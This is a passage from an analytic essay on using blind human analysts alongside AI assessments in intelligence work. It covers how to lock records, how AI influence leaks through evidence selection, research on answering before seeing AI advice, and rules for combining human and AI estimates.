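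Locking restrains analysts, but it also protects them from pressure to change their findings. Dror describes prosecutors who press forensic experts to "re-consider" or reword their reports. An official who would prefer 60% to 30% can still argue with the analyst, but can't erase the recorded 30%. Records that arrive late, or that several people finish within minutes of the AI's release, suggest that the lock has failed.

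### Opening the AI's analysis

The AI's analysis should also be locked. Language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so an operator who runs the system ten times and keeps the most convincing version has made a choice that nobody else can see. The operator should set the model version, instructions and number of runs in advance, and keep every output.

Someone then has to list the differences between the two analyses. The analysts know their own reasoning best but will tend to defend it, and the AI's operators will tend to defend the AI's. The coordinator is a better choice, with both sides checking the list for accuracy. A list of probabilities alone is of little use, so it should also cover the explanations each side considered, the evidence it relied on and how it understood the question. The list should not describe every departure from the AI's analysis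 as something the analyst "missed", because that wording treats the AI's analysis as the standard.

Small differences between the analyst's and the AI's estimates mean little, because an analyst's own estimates vary. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. An analyst who estimates 35% on Monday might estimate 42% on Friday, so a gap of that size between analyst and AI needs no special explanation.

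If the two sides meet to discuss the list, their relative rank affects the discussion. In 1976 the agencies sent relatively junior specialists to face famous and articulate members of Team B, and the Senate committee thought this weakened the exercise.

### The treaty case on a timetable

The following timetable for the treaty case is invented. It assumes that the minister can wait nine working days.

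| Working day | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | Writes the question and tests the wording on colleagues |
| 2–3 | Evidence officer | Assembles 60 documents and logs what was left out |
| 4 | AI operator | Runs the AI on the file and seals the output |
| 4–8 | Analysts A and B | Work separately and submit their records at the end of day 8, when the coordinator locks them |
| 9 | Coordinator | Opens the AI's analysis and lists the differences |

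This takes 15 person-days, of which the two analysts account for 10. A single checker might go through the AI's assessment in two.

Suppose the AI gives undeclared chips 70% and old cooling equipment 30%. Analyst A gives undeclared chips 30%, old cooling equipment 45% and the factory next door 25%. Analyst B, who has not thought of the factory, gives undeclared chips 40% and old cooling equipment 60%.

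The coordinator's list shows that both analysts' estimates are below the minister's 50% threshold for demanding an inspection, that the AI's is above it, and that only A considered the factory. A recorded the grid operator's customer list as evidence that would change the estimate, so the government now knows which document to look for. How far A and B should now revise their answers, and what the minister should do if the disagreement remains, are separate problems.

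A government with two days could use one analyst, 15 documents and a one-page record. With only a few hours, as may happen when a ship is at sea, a second analyst could still read the cargo manifest and write down what it lists before anyone mentions nuclear components to them.

### What leaks through a blind

Hiding the AI's conclusion does not remove the AI's influence if it helped at an earlier stage. Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at the US National Intelligence University, argued in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026 that generative AI affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they construct, well before anybody reaches a conclusion. A human colleague does this too, but an AI system can influence the reasoning repeatedly, with more memory and on a larger scale. Pfaff draws on theories of how people think with their tools and surroundings, and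 reports no experiment of her own. Her account still fits several ways in which a blind can fail.

The most serious problem arises when an AI has selected the evidence that both analysts read. Suppose an archive holds 200 documents on the treaty site, half pointing weakly towards undeclared chips and half weakly away. Each document multiplies or divides the odds of undeclared chips by 1.1, so someone who starts at 50% and reads everything will end at 50%. Now suppose the AI picks the 40 "most relevant" documents, and 30 of these point towards undeclared chips. The 20 extra documents on that side multiply the odds by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, so even a careful analyst who reads only this selection will end at about 87%. A second analyst working independently from the same selection would reach the same figure, and so would the AI. The example assumes that the documents are independent and that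 the analysts don't allow for the selection. The second assumption is usually reasonable, because people can rarely allow for documents they haven't seen.

Summaries cause the same problem on a smaller scale, because an AI that shortens a ten-page customs report selects which shipments to mention. The evidence officer can limit both effects by selecting documents with a fixed rule, supplying the originals, and adding a small random sample of documents that the AI rejected. If analysts keep finding important material in that sample, the AI's selection is unreliable.

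An AI can also influence the question. An official might ask a chatbot to tidy up a request for analysis, and the chatbot might turn "What is happening at this site?" into "Assess the likelihood of covert compute expansion." The coordinator can guard against this by keeping earlier drafts and asking who or what wrote each one.

Source reports are harder to screen for AI conclusions. In the ship case, an analyst used AI to format a chatbot's finding as an official intelligence report. A blind analyst who later received that report as evidence would have read the AI's conclusion without knowing it. Dror describes an equivalent problem in court, where a DNA examiner who has heard about an eyewitness identification lets it influence the DNA result, and the jury then counts the eyewitness twice. The evidence officer needs to trace each report back to the original intercept, photograph or record,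 and to count reports that rest on the same AI summary as one source.

Analysts might also use a model themselves. A total ban is the cleanest rule, but it adds a lot of work when half the file is in a foreign language. Pfaff considers AI well suited to translation and to filtering large quantities of data. Translation seems a reasonable exception if a linguist checks the important passages, but filtering does not, because it brings back the selection problem. Switching to a different company's model only partly solves the problem, because its errors are likely to overlap with the first model's. The coordinator should keep a log of prompts and look for analysts whose list of explanations matches the AI's item by item.

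The most awkward leak may come from a superior who has already read the AI's answer. They can steer the analysts towards it without revealing it, just by asking, "Are you sure you've looked hard enough at the electricity?" The best rule is that nobody who supervises the analysts sees the AI's output before the records are locked. A minister facing an urgent decision may reasonably refuse to wait, in which case the minister's office should speak to the analysts only through the coordinator. The file should also show who had read the AI's answer and when.

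Pfaff makes five recommendations to intelligence leaders:

- Require analysts to mark what AI contributed and to describe the prompts they used.
- Strengthen human methods, including channels for dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques.
- Use several AI models together with human judgment, so that analysts do not all converge on the same answer.
- Train analysts to recognise AI's limitations, such as invented facts and overconfidence.
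- Set up audit logs, validation steps and reviews after mistakes.

Marking AI contributions and keeping audit logs would let a coordinator trace a leak. The case for the others is weaker. Devil's advocacy and structured techniques have a mixed record in experiments, and different models share many errors. Training is worth having, but Dror warns that awareness of a bias does not stop it. The evidence from forensics and screening most directly supports having analysts record their own answer before they see the AI's, but none of the five requires this.

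### Cheaper forms

A blind second opinion takes analyst time and also produces false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. Single reading found 616 cancers, and the blind second reader's extra recalls found 82 more. Those extra recalls also brought in 530 women who turned out not to have cancer. In the treaty case, a false alarm might mean spending a week investigating a difference caused by a typing error. A government that can't get a blind second opinion on every question has three less demanding options.

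The table compares them with the full procedure for a service that produces 100 assessments a year. The figures are invented and include only the blind analysts' time.

| Form | Analyst-days a year | What remains exposed to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two blind analysts on every assessment | 1,000 | Only what leaks through the blind |
| One blind analyst in each team | 500 | The rest of the team |
| Two blind analysts on a random 10 assessments | 100 | The other 90 assessments |
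| One analyst who sees the AI's sources but not its conclusion | 200 | The choice of evidence |

A blind sample measures how well the ordinary review works, but does little to catch faults in cases outside the sample. If 5 of the 100 assessments contain a serious fault, there is a 58% chance that a random sample of 10 includes none of them. The sample also has to be random, because managers who choose the cases may pick easy ones, or ones on which they already distrust the AI. A sensible rule would be to blind a random sample of routine assessments, plus every assessment that could lead to military action or a public accusation.

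Keeping one analyst on a team blind to the AI's answer gives every decision some protection and provides a baseline for measuring the AI's influence on the others. However, colleagues who have read the answer may mention it to the blind analyst, who also has to defend a lone view against all of them. Rotating the role would stop colleagues from treating one person as the permanent dissenter. A single analyst's estimate is also noisy, so the team should check the reasons behind an unusual answer before acting on it.

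Withholding only the conclusion saves most of the search time, because the analyst starts from documents the AI has already found. Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend a version of this for fingerprint databases, in which the examiner's colleague runs the search and shuffles the candidates so that the examiner doesn't know which one the computer ranked first. The examiner still sees only the candidates that the computer returned. In the same way, the analyst sees only the documents that the AI selected, and an analyst who receives twelve documents about electricity and imported server racks can guess what the AI concluded.

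Forensic scientists have a partial remedy in the evidence line-up, which places the suspect's sample among others known not to match. An evidence officer could likewise mix the AI's twelve sources with 24 more from a keyword search, without marking which are which. That would disguise the AI's line of argument and might bring the factory back to the analyst's attention. It would add perhaps a day of reading, still much less than a full blind analysis takes. This is the best of the quicker methods when a service has one analyst and two or three days.

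## Showing the AI's answer after the analyst has committed

In the treaty case, analysts A and B have already recorded estimates of 30% and 40% when the coordinator opens the AI's analysis, which puts the figure at 70%. If A then reads the AI's argument and moves to 50%, the file should contain both the 30% and the 50%, so that the minister still has A's independent opinion.

It is less clear how well a recorded first answer protects the analyst's own judgment. Researchers have studied this by comparing one-step review, in which people see the case and the AI's answer together, with two-step review, in which they answer before seeing the AI's answer and may revise after seeing it.

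### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test with experts. Nineteen radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company, examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI system gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those scored at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight saw it only after completing their own answers for an image, and could then change them. The researchers took as correct the majority view of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image for an earlier dataset.

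| Measure | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

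The overall agreement rates look close because the AI flagged only 11% of possible findings. A radiologist who marked every finding as absent would have matched it 89% of the time. Agreement on the flagged findings is more informative. The gap there came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health (76% against 65%), while the two groups were almost level on critical findings (67% against 65%).

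Much of the influence seems to have come from the red triangle. Radiologists in the one-step group marked as present 20% of the findings that the AI rated just below 60% and 48% of those it rated just above, a jump of 28 points. In the two-step group, the jump was 15 points.

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about one in 20 of those that differed from it. Their final accuracy was therefore almost the same as their accuracy without the AI. They scored 90%, while the AI scored 94% on its own and disagreed with them on 11% of findings, so the AI must have been right in roughly two thirds of those disagreements.

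In return, these radiologists did slightly better when the AI was wrong. The 4-point difference applies only to findings on which radiologists usually agree. In groups this small, both that difference and the one in overall accuracy could easily be due to chance.

Fogliato and colleagues also asked the radiologists when they would want a colleague's opinion. When they saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, the one-step group wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and the two-step group 6%. For critical findings, the rates were 22% and 9%. These estimates are rough, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. If the pattern is real, it is a drawback of two-step review, because disagreement with the AI is a good reason to consult a colleague.

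Answering first took about as long on average (the two averages were 189 and 191 seconds), but individual radiologists ranged from about one minute per image to more than six, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The result is also weak evidence about strategic analysis, because a radiologist has to look at the X-ray in either arrangement, while an analyst who works through the file alone needs much more time than one who only checks the AI's assessment.

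### Experiments with the public

Experiments with members of the public have produced mixed results. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), 1,156 people estimated how likely defendants were to be arrested again or miss their trial, and 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant judged 40 real cases. The study compared several ways of presenting an algorithm's prediction, and people who made their own prediction first did best in both settings, though Fogliato and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. Participants also failed to adjust their reliance to the algorithm's accuracy under any of the arrangements, including answering first.

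Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing", which means arranging a task so that people have to think before accepting advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. Some had to answer before seeing a simulated AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it.

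When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants in the forcing conditions followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for participants who saw the suggestion immediately. Participants in the forcing conditions found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. People who worked without AI found it in 49%, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when people saw wrong suggestions immediately. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs in this analysis and found no significant differences among them, so the figures do not isolate the effect of answering first.

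Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when the AI was right, participants were less accurate with forcing (roughly 67%) than without it (roughly 72%).

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021) found no sign of anchoring in another online experiment, in which people estimated defendants' risk of rearrest. One group saw the algorithm's recommendation with the question, while the other made a prediction before seeing it and then revised that prediction. The two groups performed about equally well. Guo and colleagues later calculated how well an ideal decision-maker could have done in each condition, and the results differed. One group may therefore have used its information better than the other despite similar scores, and Guo and colleagues suggest reconsidering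 the conclusion.

### Matching faces

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), members of the public in Germany decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In the experiment closest to two-step review, 86 people first answered on their own. They saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and then had to answer again. They also judged other pairs without AI, and others with the AI's answer in view from the start.

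The table converts the two-step results into 1,000 pairs.

| Participant's behaviour | AI right (925 pairs) | AI wrong (75 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer unprompted | 827 right | 19 wrong |
| Disagreed, then switched | 58 right | 9 wrong |
| Disagreed and kept the first answer | 40 wrong | 47 right |

The first answers were right on about 88% of pairs and the final ones on 93%, marginally better than the AI alone. People accepted 59% of the correct advice they saw and 16% of the wrong advice. On the signal detection measures used earlier, these rates give a d' of about 1.2 and a c of about +0.4, so people could tell good advice from bad but leaned towards rejecting both. They were more confident after correctly rejecting advice than after making a mistake, but no more confident after correctly accepting it.

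Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between answering first and seeing the AI's answer immediately, and people were more accurate in both conditions than without AI. Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people follow advice less once they have formed their own judgment. Their comparison is uneven because people who answered first saw the advice only when they disagreed with it, while the immediate condition also included all the pairs on which they would have agreed anyway.

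Across all pairs, people ended up agreeing with the AI more often when they answered first, including when it was wrong. They shared 28 of its 75 errors when they answered first, against 21 when they saw its answer immediately. In 19 of those 28 cases, they had made the AI's mistake on their own, and because the answers matched, nothing prompted them to look again. Each person saw only about three AI errors in each condition, so this is weak evidence that answering first increases shared errors, but it does not support the idea that answering first reduces them. A coordinator who examines only disagreements between the analysts and the AI would miss shared errors, so some agreements need checking too.

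### Answering first and reading first

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) helps to separate the effect of recording an answer from the effect of studying the evidence. In the study, 278 people rated four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, on five-point scales. Everyone gave a rating after reading the product description. Some then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, while others saw the reviews first. Everyone rated the products again after each step.

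The summary moved people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 points when they read it after. The reviews had about the same influence in either order. Both groups had recorded a rating before they saw the summary, so recording an answer cannot by itself explain the difference. The group that the summary influenced less had already read the reviews, but it had also recorded one more rating.

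Some of that resistance was sensible, because a summary adds little for someone who has just read the material. The researchers had also reversed the verdicts in some of the summaries, and a reader could notice the conflict with the reviews. Still, an analyst who skims the treaty file and writes down 30% to satisfy the rules probably gets much less protection than one who has worked through the documents.

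Participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28%. This is another reason to compare an analyst's two recorded estimates instead of asking the analyst what influenced them.

### Why the results differ

The radiologists switched in about 5% of their disagreements with the AI, and the people matching faces switched in 44%. The AI's accuracy does not explain the gap, because it was right in about two thirds of the disagreements in both experiments.

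Expertise may explain part of this resistance. Radiologists often disagree about images like these, so they could reasonably treat the AI's answer as one more differing opinion. But experts don't always resist advice. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, perhaps because their first estimates were two weeks old and they had no recent answer to defend. They also gave their estimates as percentages, so they could move part of the way.

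The design of the task probably mattered as well. The face-matching program required a new answer after every contradiction. The radiologists disagreed with the AI on about four of the 33 findings per image, and could move on without responding to any of these disagreements. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening finished work takes effort, which may be why the two-step group found the AI less useful.

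The two experiments on predictions about defendants used similar participants and questions, so no such explanation is available for their conflicting results. Answering first may have a small effect on these predictions, which one experiment detected and the other did not.

### The cost of holding firm

People may defend an answer they have already given because they have invested effort in it, tend to look for evidence that confirms it, and find it uncomfortable to admit a mistake. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research by Kirkebøen and colleagues, which found that people felt more regret after reversing a decision, even though reversals improved the results. An analyst may expect more blame for abandoning a correct estimate of 30% because of the AI than for sticking to a wrong one.

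Whether this stubbornness does more harm than good depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the reviewer. Suppose answering first turns the trusting reviewer described earlier, who follows 80% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, into the sceptical one, who follows 40% and 20%. If the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, the reviewer rejects 28 more correct answers and 12 more wrong ones, a net loss of 16. If the AI is right in only 30, the same change produces a net gain of 16.

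The harm done by each mistake also matters. If following a wrong answer does three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the 12 avoided errors count as 36 and outweigh the 28 missed corrections. Kokje and colleagues suggest that more scepticism is preferable in high-risk settings such as passport control. But high stakes alone don't determine which mistake is worse. A border officer who rejects a correct warning that two faces don't match may let an impostor through, and an analyst who dismisses a correct estimate of 70% may leave undeclared chips running for another year.

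An analyst may also have a good reason for refusing to change their answer. Analyst A may already have considered the AI's argument about electricity and found a better explanation. The coordinator needs to know why A refused in order to distinguish this from stubbornness.

### Rules for revising

Keeping the first answer private seems a sensible way to make revision easier, though none of the experiments above compared private with public answers. The coordinator can lock A's 30% without circulating it, so that A does not have to back down in front of colleagues or the minister. The radiologists took part under anonymous identifiers and still rarely changed their minds, so privacy alone is unlikely to be enough. The coordinator must eventually release the first estimate to the minister, but can wait until the revision is complete.

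Asking analysts for probabilities instead of verdicts could also help, because an analyst can then partly accept the AI's argument, say by moving from 30% to 40%, without having to reverse a verdict of "no violation". Green and Chen's participants gave probabilities and benefited from answering first, and the pathologists gave percentages and revised them substantially. Neither experiment compared probabilities with verdicts on the same task, so the evidence is only suggestive.

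In another experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could choose whether to see the AI's answer, and they requested it for 27% of the face pairs. They tended to follow the answers they requested, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Leaving the choice to analysts is also weak because an analyst who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Green and Chen tested immediate feedback, in which people saw the algorithm's prediction, answered, and then learned the true outcome. These participants did no better than people without the algorithm.

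A more promising rule is to make the analyst respond to every item on the coordinator's list of differences and give a reason for either changing the estimate or keeping it. Fogliato and colleagues propose asking for written reasons when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI on a critical finding, but they did not test this. Some courts similarly require judges to justify any departure from an algorithm's prediction. Both rules are flawed for independent review because they ask for extra work only from people who disagree, which makes agreement the easier choice.

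An analyst who changes their estimate after seeing the AI's answer should name a document, an explanation or a step in the argument that they had overlooked or misjudged. "The AI estimated 70%" should not count as a reason. Suppose the AI cites a maintenance record in the file that both analysts had missed, and the record shows that the operator replaced much of the old cooling equipment last year. Both analysts then decide that the cooling explanation is half as plausible as they had thought.

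A originally gave undeclared chips 30%, old cooling equipment 45% and the factory next door 25%. Halving the weight of the cooling explanation gives 30, 22.5 and 25, which raises A's estimate for undeclared chips to 39%. B originally gave undeclared chips 40% and cooling equipment 60%. The same change gives 40 and 30, which raises B's estimate to 57%, above the minister's 50% threshold.

The two analysts made the same adjustment for the same good reason, but only one estimate crossed the line. The coordinator can tell from their written reasons that this happened because B never considered the factory. If B then reads A's record and gives the factory the same weight relative to undeclared chips as A did originally, B's estimate falls back to 39%. The coordinator should show B the AI's analysis and A's record one at a time and ask for a new estimate after each, because a final figure of 39%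 alone would not reveal that B's estimate had changed.

A government could also ask a third analyst, who has no earlier answer to defend, to make the revision. This analyst would read the two locked records and the AI's analysis, then write a new estimate. Fogliato and colleagues suggest something similar, a second radiologist's opinion when the first disagrees with the AI, and note that some child welfare hotlines require a supervisor's approval before staff can dismiss a high-risk call. They did not test this arrangement either. The third analyst would see the AI's conclusion before forming a view, and so could be anchored by it. Reading the evidence and the human records before the AI's analysis could reduce that risk. The new estimate would still not be independent, and a government that wants only independent estimates can leave every answer unrevised and combine them afterwards.

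## Combining separate human and AI judgments

The treaty file now contains three separate estimates: the AI's 70% and the two analysts' original 30% and 40%. To reach one decision about the inspection, the minister could put the question to a vote, average the numbers, or treat the disagreement as a reason to find out more. These methods differ most when the AI is wrong, which is when a government most needs human review to work.

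### A second person breaks the tie

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues tested a voting rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. At least one human therefore always supports the final answer, and no human sees the AI's answer.

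Berger and colleagues compared this rule with the usual arrangement, in which the AI gives advice and a person decides. They reanalysed 10 existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Doctors had judged skin lesions and growths in colonoscopy videos, while members of the public had judged deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and offenders' risk of rearrest. The researchers simulated the tie-breaking by taking the answers people had given without AI, forming every possible pair of people, and calculating what the rule would have decided.

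The tie-break rule was more accurate than advice in all 10 datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, although a supplementary table gives the lowest figure as 20%.

Four of the datasets also included versions in which the AI explained its advice. The tie-break rule was clearly better in 11 of these 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time. A person who is barely better than chance adds little as a tie-breaker, so the rule may also do badly on strategic questions where analysts have no real skill.

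The rule has an advantage because people are reluctant to revise their judgments. When the AI correctly contradicted them, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while a tie-breaker independently reached that answer in 71% of such cases.

### When the AI is wrong

The AI was right in 77% of cases across the datasets, so a rule that usually gives the AI's answer will do well on average. The tie-break rule was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

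When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker agreed with the person only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the AI's wrong answer as advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The 80% figure is partly an estimate, because in four of the datasets different people worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how many had changed their minds.

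The tie-breaker does badly here because people who have never seen the AI's answer still tend to make errors on the same cases as the AI. If their errors were independent, tie-breakers would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, instead of 71% of the time when it was right and 47% when it was wrong. Some dangerous skin lesions look harmless to almost everyone, including the AI. If one person spots the danger, the next person probably won't. Under the advice arrangement, the first person can keep their answer, but under the tie-break rule, the next person decides.

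The same could easily happen in the treaty case. Only analyst A thought of the factory next door. If analyst B had given more weight to the electricity figures and estimated 60%, B would have broken the tie in the AI's favour. A would have been outvoted, and nobody would have had to look into the factory.

### The two formulas

Let *h* be the accuracy of each human and *a* the accuracy of the AI. Let *r* be how often people follow right advice that contradicts them, and *w* how often they follow wrong advice that does. If all errors are independent, the accuracy of the two arrangements is:

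tie-break = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

advice = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*ar*

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the first human and the AI are both right. The middle term covers cases where only the first human is right, and the last term covers cases where only the AI is right. In the tie-break formula, the result in these last two cases is correct only if the second human is right, so *h* appears again. In the advice formula, it depends on whether the first human keeps their answer or gives it up.

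Suppose *h* is 0.7 and *a* is 0.8, and that, as in the datasets, people follow right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. The table shows how many final answers to 1,000 questions would be correct.

| Method | AI right (800 questions) | AI wrong (200 questions) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyst alone | 560 | 140 | 70% |
| AI as adviser | 642 | 112 | 75.4% |
| AI alone | 800 | 0 | 80% |
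| Tie-break | 728 | 98 | 82.6% |

The tie-break rule has the best overall accuracy. But when the AI is wrong, the rule gives the right answer only 49% of the time, compared with 56% for advice. The first analyst, working blind, disagrees with the AI in 70% of those cases, or 140 of 200. Both methods start with these correct objections but still give the wrong answer in some of the 140 cases.

The rule's lead over the AI alone is also fragile. The rule changes the AI's answer only when both analysts reject it. In this example, the analysts correct 98 of the AI's errors and overturn 72 of its right answers, a net gain of 26. With analysts who are 70% accurate, the gain disappears once the AI's accuracy passes about 84.5%.

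Overlapping errors can eliminate the gain much sooner. *The hybrid confirmation tree*, a companion paper (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), extends the formula by assuming that the AI and the second human sometimes copy the first human's answer and otherwise answer independently. More frequent copying produces a higher kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. With a kappa of 0.2 between the first analyst and the AI and 0.4 between the two analysts, the tie-break accuracy in the example falls from 82.6% to about 77%, below the AI's 80%.

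The companion paper also applied the tie-break rule to six datasets, including two in which members of the public answered geopolitical forecasting questions. In all six, the rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even where the AI was only slightly better than a single person. The rule could therefore achieve the 82.6% in the worked example under favourable conditions, but governments shouldn't expect it in practice.

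### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

A government could use disagreement as a signal that a question needs more work, rather than settling it quickly by a vote. In the example above, the first analyst and the AI disagree on 380 of the 1,000 questions, and the AI is wrong on 140 of those. Checking a question on which they disagree would therefore reveal an AI error more than one time in three, compared with one time in five for a question picked at random.

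An investigation brings in new evidence, which a third opinion does not. In the treaty case, the two analysts would outvote the AI under the tie-break rule, and there would be no inspection. Investigators would instead look for the grid operator's customer list, which A had named as evidence that could change the estimate. If the list shows that the factory takes most of the electricity, the minister has a much better reason to wait than a vote of two against one. If it shows that the factory closed last year, both analysts may have been wrong to put the probability so low.

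The AI and the analyst are both right on 56% of questions and disagree on 38%, so if investigators settle the disagreements, overall accuracy is 56% plus 38% times the share they settle correctly. If they reach the right answer in nine out of ten disagreements, overall accuracy is about 90%. They need to be right in only 63% of disagreements to match the AI alone. Berger and colleagues did not test investigating disagreements in this way, and investigators who only reread the same file might do no better than a tie-breaker.

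With 380 investigations for every 1,000 questions, a service would soon run out of people to do them. It could start with disagreements that would change the decision, as in the treaty case, and then investigate those with widely different estimates.

The order of the analysts also matters if disagreement triggers an investigation, because an AI error comes to light only when the first analyst disagrees with it. If one analyst is 60% accurate and the other 80%, starting with the weaker one exposes 60% of the AI's errors, and starting with the stronger one exposes 80%. For the most serious questions, starting with the better analyst is probably worth the extra cost. Berger and colleagues suggest using the best people as tie-breakers, because only a minority of cases reach them and their time is expensive. That makes sense for a vote, since under the formula's assumptions the pair reach the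 same overall accuracy in either order.

The companion paper describes two simple rules from research on organisations, either of which a government could use as a stopgap when a decision can't wait for an investigation. In a hierarchy, action requires everyone's agreement, while in a polyarchy one person's approval is enough. Suppose the AI and one analyst judge whether ships are carrying nuclear components, and the AI is right 80% of the time and the analyst 70%, whether or not a ship is carrying them.

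| Rule | Guilty ships boarded | Innocent ships boarded |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 80% | 20% |
| Board only if both say yes | 56% | 6% |
| Board if either says yes | 94% | 44% |

Requiring the human and the AI to agree before a ship is boarded makes sense when a mistaken boarding could start a war and the ship could still be boarded the next day. For a cheap and reversible step, such as sending a drone to take photographs, a warning from either one should be enough. In the incident involving the Chinese ship, an analyst who had read the manifest without seeing the AI's analysis and found nothing suspicious would have given commanders a reason to wait while someone checked.

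None of these rules helps when the AI and the first analyst make the same mistake. If their errors were independent, they would coincide on 60 of the 1,000 questions. The averages across the 10 datasets imply about 100, because the first person in those datasets disagreed with only about 57% of the AI's errors. Some agreements therefore need checking too, preferably a random sample.

### Weighing one estimate against another

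Some disagreements remain after an investigation, and the minister may still want a single number. Voting is crude because it counts an estimate of 51% the same as one of 99%. Averaging uses more of the information. The simple average of 70%, 30% and 40% is about 47%. Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, drops extreme estimates and takes the geometric mean of the odds, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Three estimates are too few to drop any, and taking the geometric mean of their odds also gives about 47%.

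Both averages are just below the minister's threshold, but only because the two analysts together count for twice as much as the AI. If the AI counted as much as both analysts combined, the simple average would be 52.5% and the minister would demand an inspection. Choosing better weights would require a record of how accurate the analysts and the AI have been on similar questions, which a government may not have. The minister should also see the separate estimates, because an average of 47% could mean that everybody said 47% or that the estimates ranged from 30% to 70%.

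The government could let the analyst, who knows the file and can read the AI's reasons, weigh the human and AI judgments. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, give reason to doubt that analysts would do this well. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and in some cases they also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history, or both.

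The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its estimates, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Their accuracy rose when the AI's estimates indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, but fell when the AI's estimates were uncertain.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with and without AI for the same patients. They fitted a model of this form:

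log odds of final estimate = *b* × log(strength of AI evidence) + *d* × log odds of own estimate

The strength of the AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. Someone who correctly combines two independent pieces of evidence would give each a weight of 1. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the AI evidence much less weight (*b* = 0.26) than their own view (*d* = 0.88).

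With these weights, analyst A in the treaty case would respond only weakly to the AI's judgment. Suppose a violation was as likely as not before anyone opened the file. A's 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7 for a violation, and the AI's 70% to odds of 7 to 3. If the two judgments are independent and equally reliable, they cancel out and A should move to 50%. With the radiologists' weights, A would move only to about 37%.

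The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If 15% of patients have a condition and the AI estimates a 30% chance because of a faint shadow, that estimate alone is a reason for more concern. But a radiologist who has already noticed the shadow and raised their own estimate to 50% shouldn't count it again. If anything, the AI's lower estimate is a reason to think the shadow is less worrying than they thought. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' estimates were higher on average with the AI than without it, although correct updating would have lowered them.

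Suppose analyst A and an AI read the same intelligence file, and A estimates a probability of 30% while the AI estimates 70%. If the AI's estimate rests entirely on electricity figures that A has already weighed properly, A should stay at 30%. If it rests on a customs record that A overlooked, A should raise the estimate substantially. A can't tell which is true from the number alone, so A should compare the evidence behind the two estimates before combining them.

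Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given how radiologists behave. Most cases were best decided either by the AI alone or by a radiologist who had not seen its estimate, and few by a radiologist with AI assistance. For one condition, if a missed diagnosis were harmful enough, radiologists would decide about half the cases, most of them without the AI.

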